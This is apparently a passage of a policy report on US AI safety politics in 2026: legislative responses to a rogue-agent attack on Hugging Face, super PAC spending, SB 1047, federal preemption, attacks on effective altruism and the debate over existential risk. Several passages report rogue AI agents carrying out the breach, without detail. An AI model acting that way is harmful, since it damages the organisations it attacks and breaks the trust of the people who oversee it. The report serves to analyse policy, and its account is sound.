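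The attack alone did not persuade the Senate to act. On 3 September the lead sponsors of three state laws called the recent incidents "a warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), which the New York State Assembly published. The following week, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that his employer and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Other current and former employees of the two companies spoke out.

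Senators responded within days. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that members of both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the next week. By 15 September, Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were asking Senate leaders for a vote on their bill for a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI. They cited the rogue agents in their letter, but they had introduced the bill in September 2025, ten months before the attack.

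A day later Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, planned to seek unanimous consent for a kill switch that companies would control themselves. Any senator can block such a request by objecting. Kennedy told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that a wider AI bill would be impossible before the midterms and probably in the weeks after them. Speaker Mike Johnson had already signalled that the House would not act before its six-week recess. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that President Trump dismissed the idea of an AI takeover as a hoax.

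Two of Kingdon's three streams had now come together. The attack and the resignation supplied the problem, and legislators already had policy proposals. The third stream, politics, was missing because the people who controlled the agenda did not want a law. Senators could still hold hearings, and that autumn they held one on rogue AI. Three of the five witnesses came from the network: METR's president Chris Painter, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts of runaway AI. Senators held the hearing because of the incident, and they invited these three because of the network's earlier work on testing.

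On 19 November, 26 House members founded the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, an informal group that can promote bills but can't pass them. The chairs are Moran and the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that seven of the founders are Republicans and that the announcement cited the Hugging Face breach and similar incidents at Anthropic as reasons for forming the group. No earlier plan for such a caucus is known, so the incidents were probably the main cause of its founding. The caucus intends to gather developers, independent experts and officials after the next incident, which should give the network's testers another way to reach policymakers.

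### Was it coordinated?

The Stanford Review, a conservative student publication that Peter Thiel co-founded, has claimed that effective altruists used the attack, the employees' letter and Coxon's resignation in a "premeditated effort" to win support for a government-mandated slowdown.

Some of the facts are right. Guidelight AI Standards and Encode gave the letter organisational support. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the attack together, do have the ties to Christiano and Coefficient Giving that the article describes. Other claims are wrong or doubtful:

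- The Review counts 1,300 signatories on 28 July, but the letter only reached that number several days later. It also describes the letter as a demand to slow down, when the employees asked for the means to do so.
- It names Jaan Tallinn as the founder and current leader of the Future of Life Institute. He is one of several co-founders, and Max Tegmark is its president.
- It calls Anthropic the primary funder of Public First, the campaign group that backs candidates who favour AI regulation. Anthropic had given $20 million of the $80 million that the group said it had raised by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic's staff may have given more.

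Most of the remaining evidence consists of old jobs, forum accounts, donations and personal relationships. In a field of about 1,100 people, such ties would exist with or without a plan, so they are weak evidence either way. The article also leaves out that Guidelight's leaders, Page Hedley and Steven Adler, both used to work at OpenAI. Their time there is a simpler explanation of how they could reach so many lab employees.

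The timing of Coxon's resignation is the best evidence for planning. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted his thread on X. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet Kokotajlo and Encode's general counsel reposted the thread within 15 minutes. He had evidently prepared the announcement with the newspaper and had probably told some allies. People who resign in protest often do this to be heard. The timing doesn't show that he or anyone else had been planning since July.

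In their short public account, the organisers credit Guidelight and Encode as two independent non-profits that supported the employees. Neither group is known to have answered the article. Altman's account of OpenAI's part in the wording is hard to fit into a plot by effective altruists, since OpenAI's president was then paying for the main campaign against AI regulation. No activist caused the attack. Friends and colleagues in the network clearly worked together on the letter and its publicity, but there is only weak evidence of a single plan behind the bills, the investigation, the resignation and the lab chiefs' statements.

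### Money on both sides

Leading the Future and Public First are networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. Public First co-founder Brad Carson is also president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the groups that praised the kill switch bill. The totals below come mainly from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a syndicated report that uses Public First's own figure for its spending.

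| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | One national framework with light rules | Stricter rules |
| Best-known donors | Marc Andreessen; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman | Anthropic; Dario Amodei |
| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Primary of Alex Bores | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

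Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it gave to many candidates in safe seats. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) calculates from campaign filings that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises the results. Sledge also found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group says breaks disclosure rules.

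The two sides fought hardest over Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Fortune reported in June that it was the only race in the country so far in which both sides had fought each other. Bores lost the Democratic primary that month even though Public First, which backed him, spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future, so money alone can't explain the result. Leading the Future had shown legislators what might happen to the author of an AI law, but it also lost a planned second gift of $25 million from Brockman, who withdrew it after protests from OpenAI employees.

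Leading the Future also lost most of the riskier races it backed in November. Darline Graham, a Republican senator, lost in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points, despite receiving between $4 million and $5 million in support from committees in or close to the network. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which relays reports by WIRED and TechCrunch, the Republicans Laurie Buckhout and Aaron Flint lost after receiving more than $500,000 each. Some winners did not adopt their donors' views. The network spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, Florida's next governor, who then supported state rules that its funders oppose.

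Public First helped to elect Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who both wrote state AI laws. It transferred $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, another summary of TechCrunch's reporting. Wiener had been a state senator for years and might have won anyway. Still, his election gives the network a member of Congress who has already written an AI safety law and got it passed, which no fellowship can provide.

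Lab employees also gave directly to candidates, who can spend that money on staff and advertising as they like. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* reports that by the end of March 2026, Anthropic employees had made 302 such donations worth more than $880,000, and OpenAI employees 162 worth more than $300,000. Bores received $186,000 from Anthropic's staff and Wiener more than $110,000. Federal law limits each person to $3,500 per candidate per election, so these sums required dozens of donors.

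Neither network was among the year's largest spenders. Elon Musk put more than $445 million into the election, and the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC spent $166 million. But a group that opposes regulation can achieve a lot with a small budget, because it only has to stop a bill in one chamber, while the bill's supporters have to get it through both.

### Data centres and catastrophic risk

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 of 100 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called "AI and data centers" crucial or a major factor in their choice, and two-thirds thought AI would do society more harm than good. AI safety campaigners have treated the results as a mandate, but the 56% figure combines AI with data centers, and voters may see the two very differently.

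Data centres raise local concerns about electricity bills, water, noise and land. Forty-three cities voted to restrict them. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Sherrod Brown in Ohio used unease about data centres in their successful campaigns against Republican incumbents. People who vote on these local concerns may never have thought about rogue AI, and a company that can't build in one city can train the same model somewhere else.

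In separate polling in September, the Democratic pollster David Shor found that 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. But when he ranked 39 issues by their importance to voters, AI came 22nd, about level with crime, even after a sharp rise following Coxon's resignation. A few politicians raised the threat themselves. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia attacked tech billionaires who build bunkers while warning of extinction.

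Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours guesses in his newsletter that AI was the fourth or fifth most important reason for the swing. He is an advocate for much stricter rules, and his guess is higher than Shor's ranking would suggest. His claim that the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation did more than anything else to build support in Congress is more believable, because a campaigner has little reason to credit outside events over his own side's work.

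Campaigners also differ on what to ask for. According to AP, a new group called Irreplaceable has started a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Most bipartisan bills would require much less.

Even these need Republican votes. If every Democrat supports a bill, it needs four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes most legislation requires. Overriding a veto by Trump would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. Wiblin thinks strong rules can't win such a majority without another incident at least as shocking as the last one.

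He therefore advises people in the network to write good legislation now, while there is time to think. Meanwhile, they could attach smaller measures to bills that a president can hardly veto, such as the annual defence bill. He also expects the typical legislator in the debate after a severe incident to know much less about AI than those who work on it today. Whoever has a finished text then will probably have more say over the details than anyone had in 2026.

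## How opponents block, weaken and reverse the ideas

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 after it passed the state legislature by large majorities. Opponents have also stripped clauses from bills, threatened states with lawsuits, and revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Some of them have money at stake, and some find the AI safety network a convenient political target. Others raise objections that matter regardless of whether any company or politician gains from them.

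### SB 1047

In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside groups that promote it and often help write it. SB 1047 had three: the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, which works mainly on economic policy. The first two belong to the network, so we can establish its role in this bill without relying on similar wording or people's previous jobs.

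Senator Scott Wiener's bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train, as well as modified versions if the changes cost at least $10 million, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Before training began, a developer had to be able to shut the model down completely and have a written safety and security protocol, according to Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes AI safety bill*. The developer also had to hire an outside auditor every year and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as an attack that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz summarized most of this as having a policy, publishing it and following it. He supported the bill, and his summary plays down the companies' greatest fear, that the state could sue them.

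Wiener made concessions before the final vote. An early version of the bill would have created a new state agency, made developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, and let the attorney general sue over poor precautions before any harm had occurred. In July 2024 Anthropic wrote that it would support the bill only with changes, and in August a committee adopted several of them. The amendments replaced the agency with a smaller board, removed the perjury clause, and let the attorney general seek penalties only after harm had occurred or when a threat was imminent. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it wasn't certain.

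The other opponents, including Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, kept fighting the bill. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) also lists OpenAI, which argued that the federal government should set such rules. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford warned that the bill would hurt universities and open-source developers, who publish their models and can't control the copies. Eight California Democrats in Congress asked for a veto. Nancy Pelosi criticized the bill and Elon Musk supported it (JURIST, *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth*, 2024), so the dispute didn't strictly follow party lines or set companies against everyone else.

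The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest models and could give the public a "false sense of security", since small specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that it applied strict standards to a large model's "most basic functions", even if nobody used the model in a risky setting. Newsom noted that 32 of the 50 leading AI companies were in California. In their joint statement, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's sponsors used the same number to argue that the veto was a setback for the world.

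Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047 also applied to SB 53, which has the same compute threshold, takes no account of where people use the models, and spares smaller developers from its main duties. Yet he signed SB 53 a year later, after Wiener had dropped the shutdown duty, the compulsory audits and the liability for failing to take reasonable care. The burden on companies therefore probably mattered more to Newsom than which models the law covered, although by 2025 he could also rely on a report from his own experts. Li, who had publicly opposed SB 1047, co-led that report and so helped to shape SB 53.

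### Washington against the states

The federal law that OpenAI said it preferred does not yet exist. Instead, Republicans in Washington have tried several times since 2025 to override state AI laws, which lawyers call preemption. Under the Constitution, federal law prevails over conflicting state laws, but preemption requires either a federal statute or a regulation that Congress has authorised an agency to write.

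In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed this moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. The margin exaggerates how unpopular the idea was, because a compromise between two Republican senators had just collapsed, and even Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it. Safety groups were only one part of the opposition, which Leicht describes as a broad alliance that included labour unions, child safety groups and right-wing populists. By November, Republican leaders were seeking support for similar language (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). That attempt failed too, and President Trump then acted without Congress.

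| Date | Attempt | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium in a budget bill | Senate removed it |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365: lawsuits against state AI laws, and loss of some federal broadband money for states with "onerous" ones | In force, but no court has ruled on the theory |
| March 2026 | White House framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | No statute |
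| June 2026 | Great American AI Act, a draft with a three-year block on state laws about AI development | Its sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act instead |
| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal regulation | Still a proposal |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act: no new state duties on developers for risk transparency, audits or incident reports | One of its two sponsors is rewriting it |

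Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) covers most of these steps through the views of Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). Butler argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to cancel state laws. He firmly opposes the policy, but the executive order supports his point about the president, since it only directs officials to sue and to withhold money.

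Those threats may work without a court victory. Utah's HB 286, by the Republican Doug Fiefia, would have required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish safety plans and report incidents. It passed a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the Senate soon afterwards. The letter and the timing are fairly good evidence that the White House killed it, though most state bills fail anyway. Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote, so Republican voters there evidently didn't punish him for the bill.

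Colorado is a less clear case. Its 2024 AI Act dealt with discrimination in decisions such as hiring, not with catastrophes. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that EPIC says removes important testing requirements. But Polis had doubted the original law since signing it, and the legislature had already delayed it once. Other states resisted pressure from opponents. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law that spring, although the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, had asked for a veto.

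The trade group argues for one national rule partly on the grounds that differing state laws confuse businesses. At a debate on 1 December, its president Matt Schruers said that states define AI products differently and sometimes make conflicting demands, which small businesses are least able to sort out (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The group also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. However, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue he expects from faster use of AI, and that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions.

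Fiefia answered that states can test ideas for Congress and that "three years is a lifetime in AI". But he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep subjects like child safety for the states. That division makes sense because no state can contain such risks, but it would make the federal government responsible for the network's main concern, and it has done less about it than the states.

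No federal statute overrides state AI laws as of early December 2026. Lori Trahan has published only a summary of her revised FRONTIER Act, which would leave stronger state laws in force, and a court or an agency would have to decide which laws count as stronger. The Justice Department has moved the staff and open cases of its task force for challenging state laws into a larger Super Intelligence Task Force, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the new task force as mainly concerned with the misuse of AI, but the task force's instructions also include civil lawsuits and advice against "burdensome regulation".

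States can also use existing laws. On 15 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His office's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

### The campaign against effective altruism

In September 2026, within days of Dario Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown, the Trump administration began attacking effective altruism by name. Trump blamed the backlash against AI on a "conspiracy" by China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026). The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and Under Secretary Emil Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. *This obscure philosophy has become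 Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) also quotes David Sacks, who argued that rules from a "Doomer Industrial Complex" would handicap America against China.

A memo then began to circulate in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy and reported on it on 24 September in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*. The memo claims that effective altruists "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "shrimp over families", a reference to their concern for animals. It also claims that they prefer foreigners to citizens and possible machine minds to Americans. It describes Amodei as one of the movement's builders and calls his family and professional ties "the Anthropic knot".

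Curi and Caputo attribute the memo to a political adviser to Trump who does not work for the White House, and do not name the person. On 9 November an AFP story, published by Khaleej Times as *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), called it "a White House memo". AFP quotes the same phrase about shrimp, so this is almost certainly the same document, but the story gives no evidence about who wrote it. Curi and Caputo's earlier account deserves more weight because they had the memo and were specific about where the writer worked. "White House memo" is accurate only in the sense that people there passed it around. Whether anyone there asked for it is unknown.

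Some of the connections the memo cites are real. Dario Amodei's brother-in-law, Holden Karnofsky, used to run the network's largest funder, and AFP considers Amodei a key figure in the movement's early days. But both Amodeis say they are not effective altruists, and the memo doesn't directly connect Dario to most of the views it finds objectionable. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, Singer asked how an administration that had created a Department of Government Efficiency could object to effectiveness. He thought it really objected to the movement's concern about AI. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that global health still gets much more of the movement's money than AI does.

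There is no public evidence that the campaign changed a vote. When it began, the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, was working with Democrats on a bill about catastrophic risks, and that bill did not pass before the midterms. But House Speaker Mike Johnson was already deferring to the White House, which had opposed most AI rules since 2025. Senator Josh Hawley went ahead with his hearing on rogue AI, and seven House Republicans helped found a safety caucus in November.

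The White House did not cut Anthropic off either. Five days after the report on the memo, Trump signed the voluntary accord on AI safety with six companies, including Anthropic. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, but the summer's incidents are a better explanation for that number than any reaction to the memo. The campaign may still have made some Republicans less willing to support a bill, though there would be little evidence of this unless one of them said so.

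### Who gains from the rules?

In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when companies get the rules that govern them to serve their own interests. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had made the same charge in 2023 against the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Critics can hold this view without believing in a secret plan, because compliance has fixed costs that weigh more on small companies. A requirement that costs $2 million a year takes 0.02% of a company's revenue if it earns $10 billion, but 20% if it earns $10 million. Rules that make it risky to publish a model would also remove the free competitors that keep the large companies' prices down.

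Supporters of the rules reply that the thresholds exempt nearly everyone. They also point out that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, although it supposedly favored them. Anthropic did endorse SB 53, which mostly required what the company already did, and a company can gain when its own practices become compulsory for competitors. But the competitors SB 53 applied to were OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, not start-ups.

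The objection is much stronger against licences, because a government that decides who may build a model can shut out newcomers altogether. It also applies to some extent in Europe, where the AI Act's compute threshold has no revenue test, so a small developer could cross it.

### Present harms

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who together wrote a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, answered the 2023 pause letter within days. They wrote that the letter distracted people from harms that identifiable companies were already causing, including the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They argued that talk of powerful "digital minds" also lets the people who build these systems escape responsibility. They wanted regulators to make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products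 do.

In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three survey experiments that tested part of this argument with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading headlines about AI wiping out humanity made participants worry more about catastrophe, but not less about bias or misinformation. Present harms remained their larger concern. The experiments measured ordinary people's reactions shortly after they read a headline, so they do not show how senators divide their staff's time or how foundations divide their money.

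The legislative record is mixed, but it doesn't show much evidence that concern about catastrophe displaced action on present harms. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the bill about catastrophe, in the same month that he signed AI bills on deceptive election content. In 2026 the most prominent safety groups rejected the Great American AI Act, which would have frozen state laws in return for national safety rules. They had tactical reasons, but a network that cared only about extinction would have been tempted by the bargain. Colorado weakened its law on discrimination, but business opposition and the lawsuits explain that better than anything the network did.

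### A few donors

AFP records a common complaint that wealthy effective altruists think they alone know how best to give. The political philosopher Rob Reich made a more general version of it in his 2018 book *Just Giving*. He argued that large foundations have power over public life, yet voters can't remove their trustees and they have no customers to lose. In the United States, the public also helps fund them through tax deductions. On this view, the objection holds even if Dustin Moskovitz is right about AI, because fellowships, think tanks and polls that depend on his and his wife's judgement give the couple more say over what the government discusses than any other citizens have.

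Part of the answer comes from Reich himself, who thinks foundations can serve a democracy by paying for long, uncertain projects that companies find unprofitable and politicians facing re-election ignore. AI safety fit that description well in 2015. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher attending an effective altruism conference, told AFP that nobody would take AI safety seriously today without its pioneers. He surely overstates this, but donors from the movement did pay for much of the early work. Defenders add that the movement has no leader who could direct it, and that technology companies spend heavily on the other side.

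Reich defends foundations as funders of experiments, but this defence weakens once the subject is no longer neglected. Donors who pay for early research on a strange idea give the public more options to choose from, but if they then also pay for the campaign, the congressional adviser and the outside auditor, they are helping to make the choice. Disclosure and more publicly paid experts would reduce the problem without asking donors to stop giving.

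### How strong is the case for existential risk?

Some philosophers think the arguments for existential risk can't support the policies based on them. David Thorstad of Vanderbilt University has questioned the step from human-level AI to a superintelligence that improves itself. The usual argument assumes that each improvement is about as easy as the last, but in most fields of research, ideas become harder to find and some bottleneck, such as slow experiments, limits progress. METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier is evidence against a simple slowdown, but it doesn't show whether the acceleration will last.

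Thorstad has also challenged the claim that even a tiny cut in extinction risk has enormous value. Suppose the risk is *r* in every century, and a century of human life is worth *v*. If people survive this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is *v*/*r*. An action that lowers this century's risk by *d* is therefore worth:

*d* × *v*/*r*

The cut in risk, *d*, can't exceed the risk itself, *r*, so the gain is at most *v*, the value of a single century. With a constant risk of 20%, a cut of one percentage point is worth only a twentieth of a century (0.01 ÷ 0.2). This is awkward for pessimists, because the more dangerous they think every century will be, the less a given cut in risk is worth.

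Longtermists usually reply that the danger is temporary. If people survive the next few decades and the risk then falls to 0.1% a century, the same one-point cut is worth ten centuries (0.01 ÷ 0.001), or 200 times as much. A safe superintelligence might keep the risk that low by preventing other disasters. Thorstad finds little evidence for such a lasting fall in risk.

But governments can justify prevention without appealing to the distant future. Elliott Thornley and Carl Shulman have argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough. A policy that lowers the chance that everyone alive will die by one in 10,000 would save 800,000 lives in expectation (8 billion × 0.0001), and governments spend a great deal to save far fewer.

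The "one in 10,000" is difficult to estimate. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no similar past events to count and no tested theory that predicts the outcome. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, forecasters with strong records gave a median estimate of 0.38% for the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while AI specialists gave a median of 3%. The two groups debated for months, but their estimates barely moved closer together.

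How much this matters depends on what a policy requires. The attack on Hugging Face is reason enough to require companies by law to publish a safety framework and report incidents, whether or not AI could cause human extinction. Amodei's warning that a swarm of agents might soon do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage doesn't depend on the risk of extinction either. A permanent ban on superintelligence would give up benefits that might be very large, so its supporters need to show that the risk is high, not merely that nobody can rule it out.

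### Too narrow, and too close to the labs

People who share the network's aims also criticize its strategy. In a July 2026 commentary, Leicht wrote that the handful of safety groups in Washington are all betting that public concern will bring better offers. They therefore try to defeat early deals, and they rely on the wide alliance that fought the moratorium. Most of that alliance would never trade state laws for narrow safety rules, so the safety groups have little room to bargain.

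Leicht, who admits that he liked Trahan's draft, thought the way she was treated would frighten off other legislators. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against the draft that ignored what it would do for safety, and one ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. A politician who cares about frontier AI but disagrees with the groups on copyright or jobs might conclude it is safer to say nothing.

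The groups were right to wait, and waiting has partly worked. They had objected to the bill's block on stronger state laws, and Trahan's revision dropped it after the Democrats won both chambers. But no version can pass the Senate without Republican votes, so Leicht's worry that the groups can't talk to both parties may still turn out to be right.

Lab employees' money could make the field even narrower, because those who want to spend their new wealth on policy will find few established groups to give it to. The largest groups would then grow further, and opponents could more easily portray the whole cause as an arm of Anthropic, as the September memo already did. Leicht wants donors to fund new groups with different politics and tactics, including some that can work with conservatives. This work would have to start before most of the Anthropic employees' money becomes available in spring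 2027.

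## How long the ideas take and how far they travel

California made safety frameworks mandatory two years after Anthropic published the first one. That interval is an adoption lag, the time between the first workable statement of an idea and its adoption by a company or government. A statement is workable if it is specific enough for a drafter to copy. "Make developers report models trained with more than 10^26 operations" is workable, but "regulate powerful AI" is too vague.

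After that, a company may adopt the idea, and governments may put it into soft law, meaning commitments, codes and standards that carry no direct legal penalty. A government may then make it binding, and someone may later reverse it. The bracketed figures in the table show the time since the first workable statement, mostly in calendar months.

| Stage | Compute threshold | Safety framework | Government testing |
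|---|---|---|---|
| First workable statement | September 2023, Alstott's testimony | September 2023, ARC Evals and Anthropic | May 2023, Shevlane's paper |
| First company adoption | None | September 2023, Anthropic (0) | March 2023, OpenAI with ARC Evals (2 months earlier) |
| First soft law | None | May 2024, Seoul commitments (8) | November 2023, Bletchley agreement (6) |
| First binding rule | October 2023, US executive order (6 weeks); June 2024, EU AI Act (9) | September 2025, California SB 53 (24) | June 2024, EU AI Act (13) |
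| Reversal | January 2025, Trump revokes the US order (16) | February 2026, Anthropic drops its pledge to pause (29) | None, though Britain and the US renamed their institutes in 2025 |

The compute threshold became binding within six weeks because a president could impose it without Congress, and his successor revoked it the same way. The European threshold took longer but is still in force. Enactment dates can make adoption look faster than it was. The AI Act gave the European Commission the power to examine models in June 2024, but the Commission couldn't use it until August 2026, 39 months after Shevlane's paper.

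### Ideas that nobody has adopted

The lag depends on the start date, which is partly a matter of choice. The compute threshold took six weeks from Alstott's testimony but 65 months from *AI and Compute*, the 2018 OpenAI analysis that made training runs comparable. Government testing took 13 months from Shevlane's paper but about three years from Whittlestone and Clark's 2021 proposal. The lag of zero for safety frameworks is misleading because Amodei had worked on Anthropic's policy for about three months before anyone outside the company could read it.

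Tracing only ideas that became law creates a larger bias. At least three other ideas are about as old but have made much less progress.

The proposal to license frontier developers goes back at least to the plan that Alstott sent to congressional staff in April 2023, and OpenAI publicly supported licensing that year. No American government has adopted licensing in the 44 months since Alstott sent the plan. The Trump administration came closest after Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April 2026. According to CSIS, the White House studied an order under which companies would release models like Mythos only "after they've been proven safe", but the order it issued in June only invited companies to share models before release. That month the government also used export controls to block foreigners from two Anthropic models, so it can restrict a particular model without a licensing system.

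California's SB 1047, which Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024 and Governor Newsom vetoed, included liability for catastrophic harm. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring dated 18 November 2026, lists two federal bills that would let people sue over hacking by AI agents. Both are narrower than SB 1047, and neither had become law by then.

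In November 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed an international pause agreement, a treaty that would cap training compute worldwide. Its members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap. Scholefield and colleagues describe another draft, by Tolga Bilge, under which only a joint international laboratory could train models above 10^23 operations and nobody could exceed 2.5 × 10^25. Meta's Llama 3.1, publicly available to download since 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. Governments that adopted this draft now would have to decide what to do about models already over the limit.

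Scholefield and colleagues prefer a conditional treaty, under which a network of national AI safety institutes would audit the largest projects and could pause them if the risk was unacceptable. In September 2026, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in Congress. It would pause advanced AI development in the United States until a federal safety agency exists, but it would not bind other countries.

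Among the three adopted ideas, the median lag to a binding rule is 13 months. Including the three failures, licensing (44 months so far), liability (34) and a pause treaty (37), raises the median to at least 29 months. Six hand-picked ideas can't give a reliable average, but leaving out the failures makes the network look faster than it is.

The adopted ideas mostly require companies to measure, write down or disclose something. Each of the ideas not yet adopted would let a government, a court or a treaty body stop a company or make it pay for the harm it causes. That difference probably explains more of the delay than the quality of the research does, since licensing had a detailed plan and an industry supporter before safety frameworks had either.

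### Laws against the pace of AI

METR measures AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes in half of its attempts. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months. At that rate, it would increase about elevenfold in the 24 months between Anthropic's policy and California's law. The UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have since estimated a doubling time of about four months, which would make the increase about 64-fold.

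The faster rate fits this period better. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, the leading model when Anthropic wrote its policy, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released the month before Newsom signed the law. That is a 61-fold increase. METR later lowered some recent values by up to 20%, but lowering GPT-5's by that much would still leave an increase of about 49-fold. The January table also gives a faster estimate of 89 days per doubling since 2024. METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable because its tests contain too few long tasks.

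A legislature that wrote a list of GPT-4's abilities into a bill in 2023 would have passed an obsolete law in 2025, even though most of METR's tasks involve software and a model that can work 60 times longer is not 60 times more dangerous. SB 53 avoids this problem by making each company define its own danger levels and keep them up to date. The long lag therefore gives legislators a practical reason, besides pressure from lobbyists, to leave the details to companies.

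### Counting citations

Besides shaping laws, ideas reach official reports, guidance and consultations, and researchers try to measure this with Overton, a database of policy documents. Its software extracts anything that looks like a reference from a document and searches for a match in Crossref, a register of scholarly publications.

*Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17.5 million of these documents. Only 7.7% contained a scholarly reference that the software could identify. The share was 4.7% for government documents and 31% for think tank documents.

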